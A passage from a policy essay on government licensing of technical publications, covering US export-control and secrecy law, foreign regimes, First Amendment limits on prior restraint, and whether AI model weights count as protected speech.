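State never adopted the provision. In the Federal Register (2016) notice of its new definitions, BIS said that State expected to propose a new definition of "public domain" separately.

Stagg's lawsuit then tested what the existing text requires. The firm wanted to give talks using technical data that was already in bookstores and libraries but that the government had never approved for release. State's lawyers would not promise not to take enforcement action against the firm. They argued, correctly, that moving something from an obscure journal to the internet makes foreigners more likely to find it. Commenters raised the same objection to the EAR definition.

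In December 2020 the Second Circuit ruled that the firm needed no licence. The judges found nothing in the ITAR suggesting that published information needs prior approval to count as public domain, and they gave the State Department's 2015 statement no weight because it contradicted the regulation's plain words. By this reasoning, someone who buys a newspaper containing leaked technical data may send the article abroad.

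The ruling concerned information that was already published, so it did not free an author to release a private design. The court also held that a person who changes the technical content of public data creates something new that needs a licence. It did not decide when information found only online is in the public domain, because the firm's complaint mentioned only bookstores and libraries. The trial judge had concluded that an online collection can be a "library" but that the internet as a whole is not one.

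University staff tend to follow the cautious reading. In *Publicly available, public domain, and open source*, the University of Nevada, Reno tells researchers they can make ITAR information public only by the listed means or with the State Department's explicit authorisation.

### Defence contractors and grantees

The Defense Department mostly controls publication through contracts. Its standard disclosure clause has long barred contractors from releasing unclassified information about a contract without written approval from the contracting officer, who manages the agreement. Contractors must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. A contractor who disagrees with a refusal can argue with the department or pursue a contract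 dispute, but authors have no separate tribunal.

The Department of Defense's proposed rule *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data and Technology From Public Disclosure* (2016) treated public disclosure as equivalent to "providing uncontrolled foreign access". A draft of the rule dates these requirements to 1985. The rule applied to the department's offices, contractors and grantees. It expressly added no controls on private companies or individuals beyond those in export law and their own agreements, even if the department held a copy of their data.

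The Department of Defense also shares unpublished technical data with companies that it has certified. To apply, a company identifies itself, names a person to look after the data and explains why it needs the data, which takes about 20 minutes. About 24,000 US companies had active certifications in 2016, and the department spent about $572,000 a year on the programme, with the equivalent of six full-time staff. The programme is cheap because officials check who will receive the data and do not have to judge whether each document would be dangerous if anyone could read it, as they would when licensing publication.

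### Intelligence employees

People given access to the most sensitive intelligence sign agreements to submit their writing for review before showing it to anyone without clearance. The duty lasts for life and can cover novels, speeches and opinion articles if they touch on intelligence matters. At the CIA, a review board decides whether the text contains classified information. For former employees that is the only test, so the board cannot refuse permission just because a book is embarrassing. It aims to answer within about 30 days. An author can appeal inside the agency and then go to court, where judges usually defer to the government on what is classified. If an author publishes without permission, the government can sue for the profits even if the text contains no secrets.

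The CIA's board received a few dozen submissions a year in the late 1970s and more than 8,000 in 2014, according to figures cited by former officials in a lawsuit. Reviewing long manuscripts can take much longer than 30 days.

John Bolton, a former national security adviser, submitted the manuscript of his memoir for review at the end of 2019. After months of edits, the reviewing official concluded that it no longer contained classified information, but the White House began a second review and never sent him formal clearance. He published anyway. In June 2020 a federal judge found that Bolton had probably broken his agreement, but refused to stop the book because hundreds of thousands of copies had already shipped. The review requirement gave the government control over publication for several months, until the publisher sent out the books.

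### Nuclear weapons information

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category. A document does not have to be stamped to be restricted. A physicist who worked out a weapon design at home, without government funding or access to secrets, could in principle have created Restricted Data.

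Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act stays restricted even after publication, unless the government decides to declassify it. The Energy Department decides whether the data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", together with the Defense Department if the data mainly concern the military use of weapons. Anyone can propose that the Energy Department declassify something, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer. The government can also ask a court to stop a publication, as it did in 1979 with a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to harm the United States can lead to life imprisonment.

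This is the closest US law comes to a rule that dangerous knowledge stays controlled wherever it comes from and however many people have read it. But it covers an unusually narrow subject, and the government's weapons laboratories employ many of the people who can tell whether a description of a bomb is accurate. Because the information stays controlled, Energy Department policy forbids these experts to comment on whether anything in the open literature is classified or correct, so they cannot publicly correct a dangerous error in a published article.

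### Australia, the European Union and Japan

In the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, technology is in the public domain if it "has been made available" without restrictions on its further dissemination. This wording leaves unclear whether an author needs a licence to make the technology available in the first place, and governments that use almost the same words have reached different answers.

In Australia, the Defence Trade Controls Act 2012, as amended in 2015, requires a person to get approval before publishing previously unpublished technology from the munitions part of the national control list. The Minister for Defence, usually through officials, decides whether publication would prejudice Australia's security, defence or international relations. Dual-use technology needs no approval, but the minister can prohibit a particular publication by notice on the same grounds. Breaking either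 rule can lead to ten years in prison. The Defence Department's export control office aims to decide routine applications within 15 working days and complex ones within 35. An applicant can ask for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal.

An earlier version of the Act would have required approval to publish dual-use technology as well. Universities objected that this would cover a lot of ordinary science, and the 2015 amendment dropped the requirement and relied instead on the minister's power to prohibit publication. This removed most of the paperwork, but the minister can only prohibit a publication if someone tells him about it in time.

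The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 takes the opposite approach. Uploading controlled technology so that people outside the EU can get it is an export, and the exemption covers only technology that is already public, so an author's intention to publish is not enough. Dutch authorities applied this reading to a study of bird flu in 2012. Under it, sending a manuscript to an American journal can need a licence. The national authority in the author's country decides whether to grant one, taking account of international commitments, foreign and security policy, and the risk of misuse. National law governs deadlines and appeals, so co-authors in different member states can face different procedures.

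The EU exempts basic scientific research, but defines it more narrowly than the US defines fundamental research. The EU definition covers work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, not work aimed primarily at a specific practical goal. A practical method for making something could therefore fall outside the exemption even if a university scientist developed the method and always meant to publish.

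Japan's rules are close to BIS's. A ministerial ordinance exempts transfers made to put technology in the public domain, and gives sending a conference manuscript and submitting a journal article as examples. An author does not have to notify the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which issues export licences, or wait for a decision.

The table compares the rules for an author who wants to post an unpublished, unclassified design on an open website. It covers only designs that are on the relevant control list and did not come from basic or fundamental research.

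| Place | Military design | Dual-use design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Licence or other approval, on State's reading | No licence, except for some encryption software and gun files |
| Australia | Approval | No approval, but the minister can prohibit publication |
| European Union | Depends on the member state's arms export law | Licence |
| Japan | No licence | No licence |

If a French and a Japanese engineer wrote a paper together on a controlled dual-use process, only the French engineer would need permission to publish it. If the Japanese engineer had developed the process alone, he could publish it without permission, and his French colleague could then send it anywhere.

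### How many papers a licensing office would have to read

arXiv, a preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, received about 24,000 papers a month in late 2024, and its submissions have grown almost every year. If 1% of the papers needed review, the office would get 240 cases a month, or about 2,900 a year. Each additional 1,000 papers a month would add ten cases a month.

BIS handled about 38,000 licence applications in fiscal year 2023, or roughly 3,200 a month, so the papers would increase its caseload by about 8%, which seems manageable. If each paper took a specialist two days, 24 people could do the work.

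Finding the 1% is harder. Suppose authors cannot reliably judge their own papers, so the office screens all 24,000 for ten minutes each. That would take 4,000 hours a month, which would require about 25 more people. Suppose also that the screeners catch 90% of the papers that need review and wrongly flag 5% of the others. They would flag 216 papers correctly and 1,188 wrongly. The office would have about 1,400 cases a month instead of 240, and about 85% of the papers it delayed would be harmless. At two days each, the full reviews would need about 140 specialists.

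The screening rates are invented, and arXiv covers only part of the literature. It has relatively little laboratory biology or chemistry, where many of the most worrying papers would appear. Researchers worldwide publish more than three million science and engineering articles a year, and 1% of those would be over 2,500 a month, close to BIS's monthly caseload. No single government could require licences for all of them. But a licensing rule for a few precisely defined methods might cover far less than 1%. The estimate depends mostly on how narrowly officials can describe the work they want to review, and on whether authors can recognise it without help.

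### The case for licensing

Prepublication licensing applies while the government can still control whether information is released, and Bolton's publisher showed how quickly the government can lose that control. After release, a penalty can only discourage future authors.

Licensing can also avoid the unilateralist's curse, because a licensing office can apply one judgment to every laboratory that holds the same dangerous result, including any that would publish if restraint were voluntary. The office may also know things the authors don't, such as which foreign programme lacks a particular step.

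Evidence that licensing has prevented serious harm is hard to find. Few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1954, but enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make and governments guard them closely, so it is unclear how much secrecy about designs has helped. Successful refusals are also usually secret. Through the contractor and intelligence systems, a government can make thousands of people submit their work every year, but this is not evidence that it could do the same with scientists who have signed nothing and whose names it doesn't know.

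### The case against licensing

Delay is the best-documented drawback. Stagg's firm sued in October 2015 and waited until early 2019 for a court to rule that its talks needed no licence. The appeal then lasted until December 2020. Defense Distributed lost nearly two years. Both disputes involved an agency whose rules gave authors no firm deadline for a decision. Australia's targets suggest that a system covering a small category can be faster, although actual waits may differ from the targets. Universities accept sponsor reviews of 30 to 60 days, so a reliable limit of that length would probably be tolerable for most papers, but much less so for papers about a software flaw that attackers are already using or a treatment during an epidemic.

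Reviewers also have a reason to refuse too much. An official who approves a dangerous paper may lose her job, while nobody may find out about a useful paper she blocked. Thomas Kean, who chaired the US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, estimated that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. That is one person's impression of a different system, but the incentives are similar. Courts can be cautious too. When Stagg's firm asked in November 2015 for permission to speak while its case continued, it gave no details of the data it wanted to use, and according to the Second Circuit, the trial judge felt bound to assume "the worst case scenario".

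Strict rules can also push work to other countries. When the United States controlled encryption software as a munition in the 1990s, the OpenBSD project, which makes a free operating system, kept its cryptographic work in Canada, where US rules did not apply. Software developers can move more easily than a laboratory full of equipment and students. Universities warned in 2015 that companies would stop sponsoring research, but they had an interest in the outcome, and nobody tested their prediction because State retreated. Still, a licensing rule in one country would leave the Japanese engineer in the earlier example free to publish.

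The reviewer also needs to understand the paper, and in a new field the people best able to judge a result are often its authors and their competitors. If the office hires outside experts, it has to show them the manuscript, and each additional reader can leak it. A central archive of refused papers would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, because the office would already have picked out the dangerous ones.

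Officials with expertise in the subject can still disagree about what their own rule means. Bernstein got one answer about public libraries from a State Department official and the opposite answer from the government's lawyers. An author who gets conflicting answers may decide not to publish, and the office will have no record of that decision. American authors could also challenge the licence requirement itself as a prior restraint.

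## Constitutional limits on licensing publication in the United States

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech or of the press. An author who objected to asking permission before publishing would probably argue in four steps:

1. Publishing information is speech.
2. A requirement to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint.
3. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional.
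4. Courts should therefore presume that it is unconstitutional to require a licence to publish.

The fourth statement follows from the first three. But it is only a presumption, which the government can overcome with a good enough reason, and each of the first three has exceptions.

### Which publications are speech

A journal article is speech, even if it covers a technical subject, such as machine tools, that few people understand. The First Amendment covers information as well as opinions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about records of which drugs doctors prescribe, the Supreme Court repeated that creating and sharing information is speech.

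The government can still regulate speech that is part of conduct it has the power to forbid. For example, the First Amendment does not protect someone who supplies the floor plan for a bank robbery they have agreed to help commit. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court went further and let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as using international law, because the training could free up the groups' resources for violence. But the Court stressed that the ban covered only work coordinated with those groups, and that anyone could still speak independently about the same subjects.

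Courts have also let governments punish people for distributing instructions. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) lists cases about tax evasion, illegal drugs and murder for hire. These cases mostly depended on evidence that the distributor meant to help someone commit a crime. Scientists who publish in journals rarely have that intent.

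So the first premise is safe for a paper addressed to the public, weak for advice given to a particular foreign weapons maker, and most uncertain for files that a machine can run, such as the gun files the Third Circuit considered in 2026.

### When a licence is a prior restraint

Prior restraints and criminal penalties after publication both discourage speech, but courts are more suspicious of prior restraints because the public cannot judge whether an official was right to suppress something it never sees. An official can also refuse permission without proving anything to a jury.

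Some licences that affect publishers are not prior restraints in this sense. A newspaper, for example, needs a building permit for its printing works like any other business. People can also agree to limit their freedom to publish, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let the government enforce such an agreement against a former CIA officer. The contractor and intelligence systems are therefore easier to defend under the Constitution than a rule for scientists who have signed no such agreement.

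Justice Department lawyers have rejected the argument that an export licence restricts only sending things abroad, not publishing, when the rule covers an author with no foreign customer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) also considered a proposal to exempt some exporters who had obtained a written exemption from the State Department. It concluded that having to ask for the exemption was as much a prior restraint as having to ask for a licence.

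Government pressure can be a prior restraint even without a licence. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books but sent distributors lists of objectionable ones, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The ruling could matter for reviews that the government calls voluntary. In September 2026 an advocacy group sued for records about one such framework for AI models, including records about its legal authority, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

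### What the government has to prove

The modern standard comes from *New York Times v. United States* (1971). That June, the *Times* began printing extracts from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The government got a court order that stopped the articles for about two weeks, until the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court cited the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints and held that the government had not overcome it.

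The opinion did not explain what would overcome the presumption, and all nine justices wrote separately. Lower courts and commentators usually quote Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion Justice Byron White joined. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Justice William Brennan would have required harm comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea, an example from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). White added that Congress had not authorised orders blocking publication, and that the government might be able to prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

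Irreparable damage is the easiest of Stewart's conditions to meet, because nobody can recall a widely copied document. Certainty, directness and immediacy are much harder to show. A published laboratory method kills someone only if a reader finds it, wants to misuse it, obtains the materials and carries out the work, and any of these may not happen. In terms of the earlier formula, Stewart's test does not let a very large harm, H, make up for a small probability, p. Under the option-value argument, by contrast, a small chance of an enormous permanent harm can justify waiting.

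In 1979 a federal district court in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing a 3,350-word article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had used unclassified sources and interviews, but the government considered the article Restricted Data, the category of nuclear weapons information that stays secret wherever it comes from. The court temporarily barred publication on 9 March, after hearing from both sides (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Later that month Judge Robert Warren replaced that order with a preliminary injunction.

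According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, Warren accepted that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but thought that wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The Fifth Circuit made a similar comparison when it refused to let Defense Distributed post its gun files.

Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act, unlike any law in that case, expressly allowed the government to ask for an injunction. He also believed that Morland's article met Stewart's test. That is hard to accept, because the harm he feared, though enormous, was neither immediate nor certain. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster, not that it would let a reader build one at home. Such a country would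 still need a working fission bomb, special materials and years of work.

The injunction lasted about six months. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes a letter from physicists at Argonne National Laboratory to Senator John Glenn that identified published sources revealing the secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), they argued that the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public, so the injunction was not keeping them from other countries. Warren refused in a classified opinion that the defendants could not read in full.

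Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen with an interest in nuclear weapons, described the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published the letter and several more threatened to. The government dropped its case, the appeals court vacated the injunction, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

The case is the best American example of a court stopping a technical publication because the information was dangerous. It has little value as precedent, since a trial judge's opinion binds no other court and the appeals court never ruled on whether he was right. It gives the government even less support as evidence that secrecy works. Officials were trying to hold back an idea that several outsiders could work out from public sources, so q, the chance that someone else would publish it, was high from the start. They also confirmed to readers that the Argonne letter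 was accurate by classifying it. An injunction might work better against a result that only one laboratory has.

### What a licensing office would need

The Supreme Court has not banned licensing of speech altogether, and one line of cases describes the procedures that a lawful system would need. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit films to a state board before showing them. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court struck down the system because it lacked three safeguards:

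- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the law can forbid it. The exhibitor does not have to sue.
- The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period, and can hold the film back only briefly while the court considers it.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court gave a sense of what "promptly" means when it read time limits into the customs law on obscene imports, allowing 14 days to start court proceedings and 60 days to complete them. Other cases add that officials need clear standards, because an official with unlimited discretion can refuse a licence out of dislike for the speaker.

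The Court has relaxed these demands for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices in the lead opinion thought the city did not have to go to court itself. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system for large events in parks did not need the *Freedman* procedures, because the rule had nothing to do with what people would say there. Licensing the publication of technical information is much closer to what Maryland's film board did, since an official has to read the work and decide whether the public may see it.

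ITAR licensing would do badly on this test because the State Department has wide discretion and no firm deadline, and because the author has to bring any lawsuit.

The Commerce Department's procedural safeguards are slightly better. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is supposed to decide a licence application, or refer the dispute to the president, within 90 days, though the clock can be paused. But Congress has exempted most BIS export decisions from ordinary judicial review. BIS can also avoid the usual process of publishing a rule and inviting comments. As Lawfare explains, it can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is-informed letter". These powers were designed for shipments of goods. If BIS used them on publications, authors would have a strong procedural complaint even if the government had good reason to worry about the content.

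Good procedures might not be enough to make licensing constitutional, however. Maryland's board was looking for obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect, so it only had to identify them. A correct and dangerous chemistry paper is not in any unprotected category. An office with short deadlines and quick access to a judge would still have to justify suppressing protected speech, and the judge might apply Stewart's test.

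### The Justice Department's opinions on the ITAR

Government lawyers reached similar conclusions long before the disputes over gun files and AI. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, wrote four relevant opinions between 1978 and 1984.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel answered an inquiry from Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, about scientists working on cryptography without government money or supervision. It concluded that requiring them to get a licence under the ITAR before disclosing their ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The office thought the State Department might be able to fix the problem by writing more precise standards and taking on the burden of getting prompt judicial review whenever it refused a licence. These are essentially the *Freedman* safeguards.

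The State Department then proposed new regulations that narrowed what counted as an export but did not add the review procedure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) sorted the transactions that the new text would cover into three groups:

- **Helping a foreign enterprise under a contract or other arrangement.** The government can require a licence, because the technical advice is part of the conduct of helping the enterprise get weapons technology. The opinion's more exotic example is an industrial spy who passes secrets to his foreign employer.
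- **Promoting a sale of arms or technical data.** The government can require a licence here too, because the rule against prior restraints has only limited application to advertising.
- **Sharing technical data with no connection to a foreign enterprise**, while knowing or having reason to know that someone might take it abroad and use it to make arms. A licence requirement here is presumptively unconstitutional.

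The lawyers' examples of the third group were a university lecturer and an engineer who talks about theory with foreign friends at home. Someone who posts a design on an open website also fits this group. The opinion allowed for special circumstances such as a grave and immediate threat to national security, but it gave the State Department no general power to require people to get licenses just because foreigners might learn from them.

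The lawyers admitted a difficulty with the first group. A person who advises a bank robber is helping with a crime, but a French company that builds a rocket in France breaks no American law. They answered that the government still has a compelling interest in keeping sensitive technology from foreign enterprises, and can pursue that interest by controlling the Americans who take part.

Later in July 1981, the office reviewed draft Commerce Department rules on technical data for civilian goods. It found that these too would impose an unconstitutional prior restraint on a wide range of protected speech.

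In the 1984 opinion, U.S. Department of Justice lawyers found the State Department's next draft better but still had serious doubts about part of it. The State Department wanted to stop one federal agency from freeing another agency's information for export by releasing it without permission. In a footnote, the lawyers doubted that this would work, because they did not know how the government could "recapture" information that any agency had made public. They could not conceive of a case in which the government could constitutionally restrict exports of information already in the public domain.

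That goes beyond anything in the EAR and suggests that the exclusion for published information may be partly a constitutional requirement that BIS could not simply repeal. But the footnote is about information that the government had released, and some judges have been less favorable to exporters. In *United States v. Posey* (1989), the Ninth Circuit rejected the defendant's argument that he could send military technical data to South Africa because Americans could get it under the Freedom of Information Act.

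None of these opinions binds a court. The executive branch normally follows the office's advice until the office withdraws it, but Justice Department lawyers still defended the licensing of encryption software throughout the 1990s, and the State Department claimed in 2015 that publication needs its approval. The opinions are most useful to an author in court against the Justice Department, whose own lawyers wrote them.

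### Five cases on technical data and code

*United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) is the main case on advice to a foreign company. Edler, an American aerospace firm, agreed to give a French firm technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused to license the exports, but Edler sent the information anyway and was convicted. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit upheld the licensing system but interpreted it as covering only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific articles on the Munitions List. If the data had both peaceful and military uses, the government also had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended to use it for military purposes. The court ordered a new trial on that basis.

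*Edler* is still a precedent in the western states, and the 1981 opinion relied on it heavily. But *Edler*'s reasoning supports controls on deals with foreign customers, not on publication. The Ninth Circuit has since become more comfortable with the ITAR. In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), which also did not involve publication, the court upheld an engineer's conviction for trying to export naval technical data to China. It treated the controls as content-neutral, meaning they were not aimed at the ideas in the data.

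The next three cases came out of the dispute over encryption software. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that printed the source code of several encryption programs. The department told him anyone could export the book, but he needed a licence to export a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a trial judge in Washington, D.C., upheld that decision. He assumed that the code was speech, but reasoned that the government was regulating the disk because of what a computer could do with it. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, and never ruled on the constitutional question. The trial judge's decision is not binding, but the government could cite it to support the distinction BIS later drew, for guns, between a book and a machine-ready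 file.

Daniel Bernstein, by contrast, won his case. He had asked the State Department for permission to publish an encryption program, Snuffle, and a paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts that the department refused for both. The trial court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 so did a Ninth Circuit panel. The panel compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. It found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards, but it expressly left open whether compiled object code is speech.

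The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. Before they ruled, the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The withdrawn opinion has no legal force, though people often rely on it when they say that courts have established that "code is speech."

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is binding on federal courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It sent the case back without ruling on whether the licence requirement was constitutional, so that the trial court could consider the government's interest under regulations that BIS had just loosened.

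Orin Kerr, a law professor, objected that a thing is not speech just because people can learn from it, much as Judge Krause did in the Third Circuit's gun-file case. Rozenshtein uses the objection to argue that code should count as speech only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. This test is harder to apply than the one in *Junger*, because a court would have to weigh the two roles.

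The last case, *Stagg* (2020), interpreted the wording of the ITAR without deciding the First Amendment question. Its interpretation binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. If the State Department rewrote the definition of "public domain" to require approval, courts would have to decide the First Amendment question.

No court in these five cases upheld a requirement to get a licence before publishing a paper. The government succeeded twice, once over a deal with a foreign firm and once over a disk of software, and both times the court reasoned that the government was regulating something other than the communication of ideas.

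### Whether model weights are speech

Supporters of licensing the release of AI models can try to extend that reasoning to model weights. No American appeals court seems to have decided whether the First Amendment covers distributing weights, so the debate is mostly among law professors and advocates.

Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment generally does not protect the release of model weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Someone who knows a little Python can read the code for a small model, while even an expert cannot tell what billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. On this view, weights resemble object code. He accepts two exceptions. If someone released weights as a protest, the First Amendment would apply, but the government could still win. A restriction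 might also interfere with people's right to use a model, as a ban on selling a video game would interfere with players, but most people use AI models through a company's service and do not need the weights.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that a training process produces weights, not a human writer, so weights do not carry a person's message to an audience that could understand it. The article defended SB 1047, a California bill (later vetoed) that would have required developers of the most powerful models to show that their models were reasonably safe or to take precautions. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify releasing weights as conduct.

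Paradis disagrees, at least about language models. He separates an AI system's algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from its weights, which are data. The weights of a language model encode a huge collection of human speech, and people decide what goes into that collection. The Supreme Court protects editors who select and arrange other people's speech, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it applied this principle to social media companies that use algorithms to select and arrange speech. Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC. He concludes that rules on developing and releasing language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

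A good reply to the objection that nobody can read model weights is that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and a song encoded that way is still speech.

The comparison with a compact disc supports Paradis's argument less than it first appears to, because a player reproduces the song the musicians recorded, while a language model produces sentences nobody chose, in answer to requests its developer never saw. Paradis accepts that there is a difference of degree but sees no basis in existing law for treating the two differently. His point about selecting the training data is stronger, but it supports protecting the choices that go into a model more than the release of the finished file. A government that dictated the political slant of the data would be interfering with those choices, whereas one that restricted models because they can find and exploit flaws in software would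 have a different purpose.

Advocates have argued harder for constitutional protection since the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption controls. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, called for people to look for test cases with good facts and for plaintiffs outside the AI companies. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the issue of the newsletter thezvi that quotes him, is doubtful. It argues that governments already regulate many things that are as much speech as an AI model is, and that officials would work around or ignore a ruling they found unacceptable.

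Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a paper supervised by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares model weights to object code, but considers the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss likely to be protected. Mark treats a law classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only with hard evidence of harm. Mark presents the paper as a starting point, and advises lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection and to design rules that would survive it.

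Vagle (2026) takes a similar position in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. He considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections. This is sensible for a government that wants its rule to last, because clear standards, deadlines and access to a judge may save the rule if courts decide that weights are speech, and would be a small burden if they don't.

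### What a court would have to decide

If BIS required a licence before anyone could post the weights of models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, a court might never reach the First Amendment. It would probably first ask whether Congress had given BIS this power, because judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions when a statute will settle the case. In the first lawsuit over the June restrictions, Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its platform on one of the restricted models, argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and emergency legislation, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

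If the court found that Congress had authorised the rule, the result would depend on who was suing. The Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's claim in 2026 because the company had not explained what its files did and how people used them. A company releasing weights so that customers can run its model would have trouble showing that the file communicates ideas. A researcher who studies how models work inside would have a stronger case, because she could say that she and her colleagues examine weights to learn from them, as cryptographers examined Bernstein's code. Salib and his co-authors cite the difficulty of this research as evidence that weights are unreadable, but the research is also evidence that some people try to read them.

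The court would then ask why the government had made the rule. If the government made it because of what the model could do, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, the strictest test that Salib and his co-authors expect. Under that test, the rule must further a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. Strict scrutiny would be more likely if the government made the rule because of what people might learn or come to believe from the model's answers.

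Finally, the government would have to support its account of the danger. Courts defer considerably to officials on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of a social media app raised First Amendment concerns, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. But Congress had passed that law after a long investigation. In the Anthropic case, The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had not publicly explained its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that someone had found a way around one model's safeguards, which the company considered a minor problem. A judge would have more reason to defer to a published rule supported by evidence than to a letter that provides no evidence.

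### Why a rule on weights is likelier to survive than a rule on papers

A paper can cause harm only if someone reads and understands it. If the government suppresses a paper to prevent that harm, it is suppressing the paper's ideas and cannot easily claim that its rule is content-neutral. Model weights can cause harm even if the person running them on a computer understands nothing about them. The government can therefore regulate weights for what they do, as courts have let it do with software that decrypts DVDs.

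A rule against publishing a model's weights also leaves the developer more ways to speak than a rule against publishing a method leaves an author. The developer can still describe the model, publish its training code and let people use it through a website. An author who may not publish her method has no comparable substitute, because the method is what she wanted to tell people. Courts consider such alternatives when they apply intermediate scrutiny.

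The *Freedman* safeguards would also be easier to provide for models than for papers. Few developers can train the most capable models, so a licensing office might see dozens of cases a year and could decide each one in weeks. Officials could base their decisions on tests of the model, whereas with papers they would have to screen thousands of manuscripts and guess how a hostile reader might use them.

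These advantages depend on how the government writes the rule. Safety tests for language models usually examine text, and a test that fails a model for the opinions in its answers would look like censorship. Mark warns that even a test for bioweapon instructions might count as content-based and face strict scrutiny. Paradis and Mark point out that national security rules sometimes survive strict scrutiny, as the ban on training terrorist groups did, but the government would lose much of its legal advantage if it had to meet that standard.

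A rule covering only model weights would avoid this constitutional problem but control less. If a laboratory published a detailed paper on how it trained a dangerous model, a competitor with enough money and chips could train its own. Because of the First Amendment, the government would find that paper harder to stop than any other part of the process.

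## Voluntary review before publication

A government that only asks to see work before publication avoids most of the constitutional problems of licensing, because authors who dislike the advice can publish anyway. Authors therefore need a reason other than the law to cooperate. Some have cooperated because they shared the reviewers' fear of an enemy, or because journal editors would not print a paper until the reviewers had answered. Others wanted credit they had been promised for later, or expected review to become compulsory if they refused.

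### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces the first attempt to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York. By March 1939, experiments in Paris and at Columbia University had shown that a splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Szilard and his friends proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships share manuscripts privately and keep sending papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay printing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had answered an earlier plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority.

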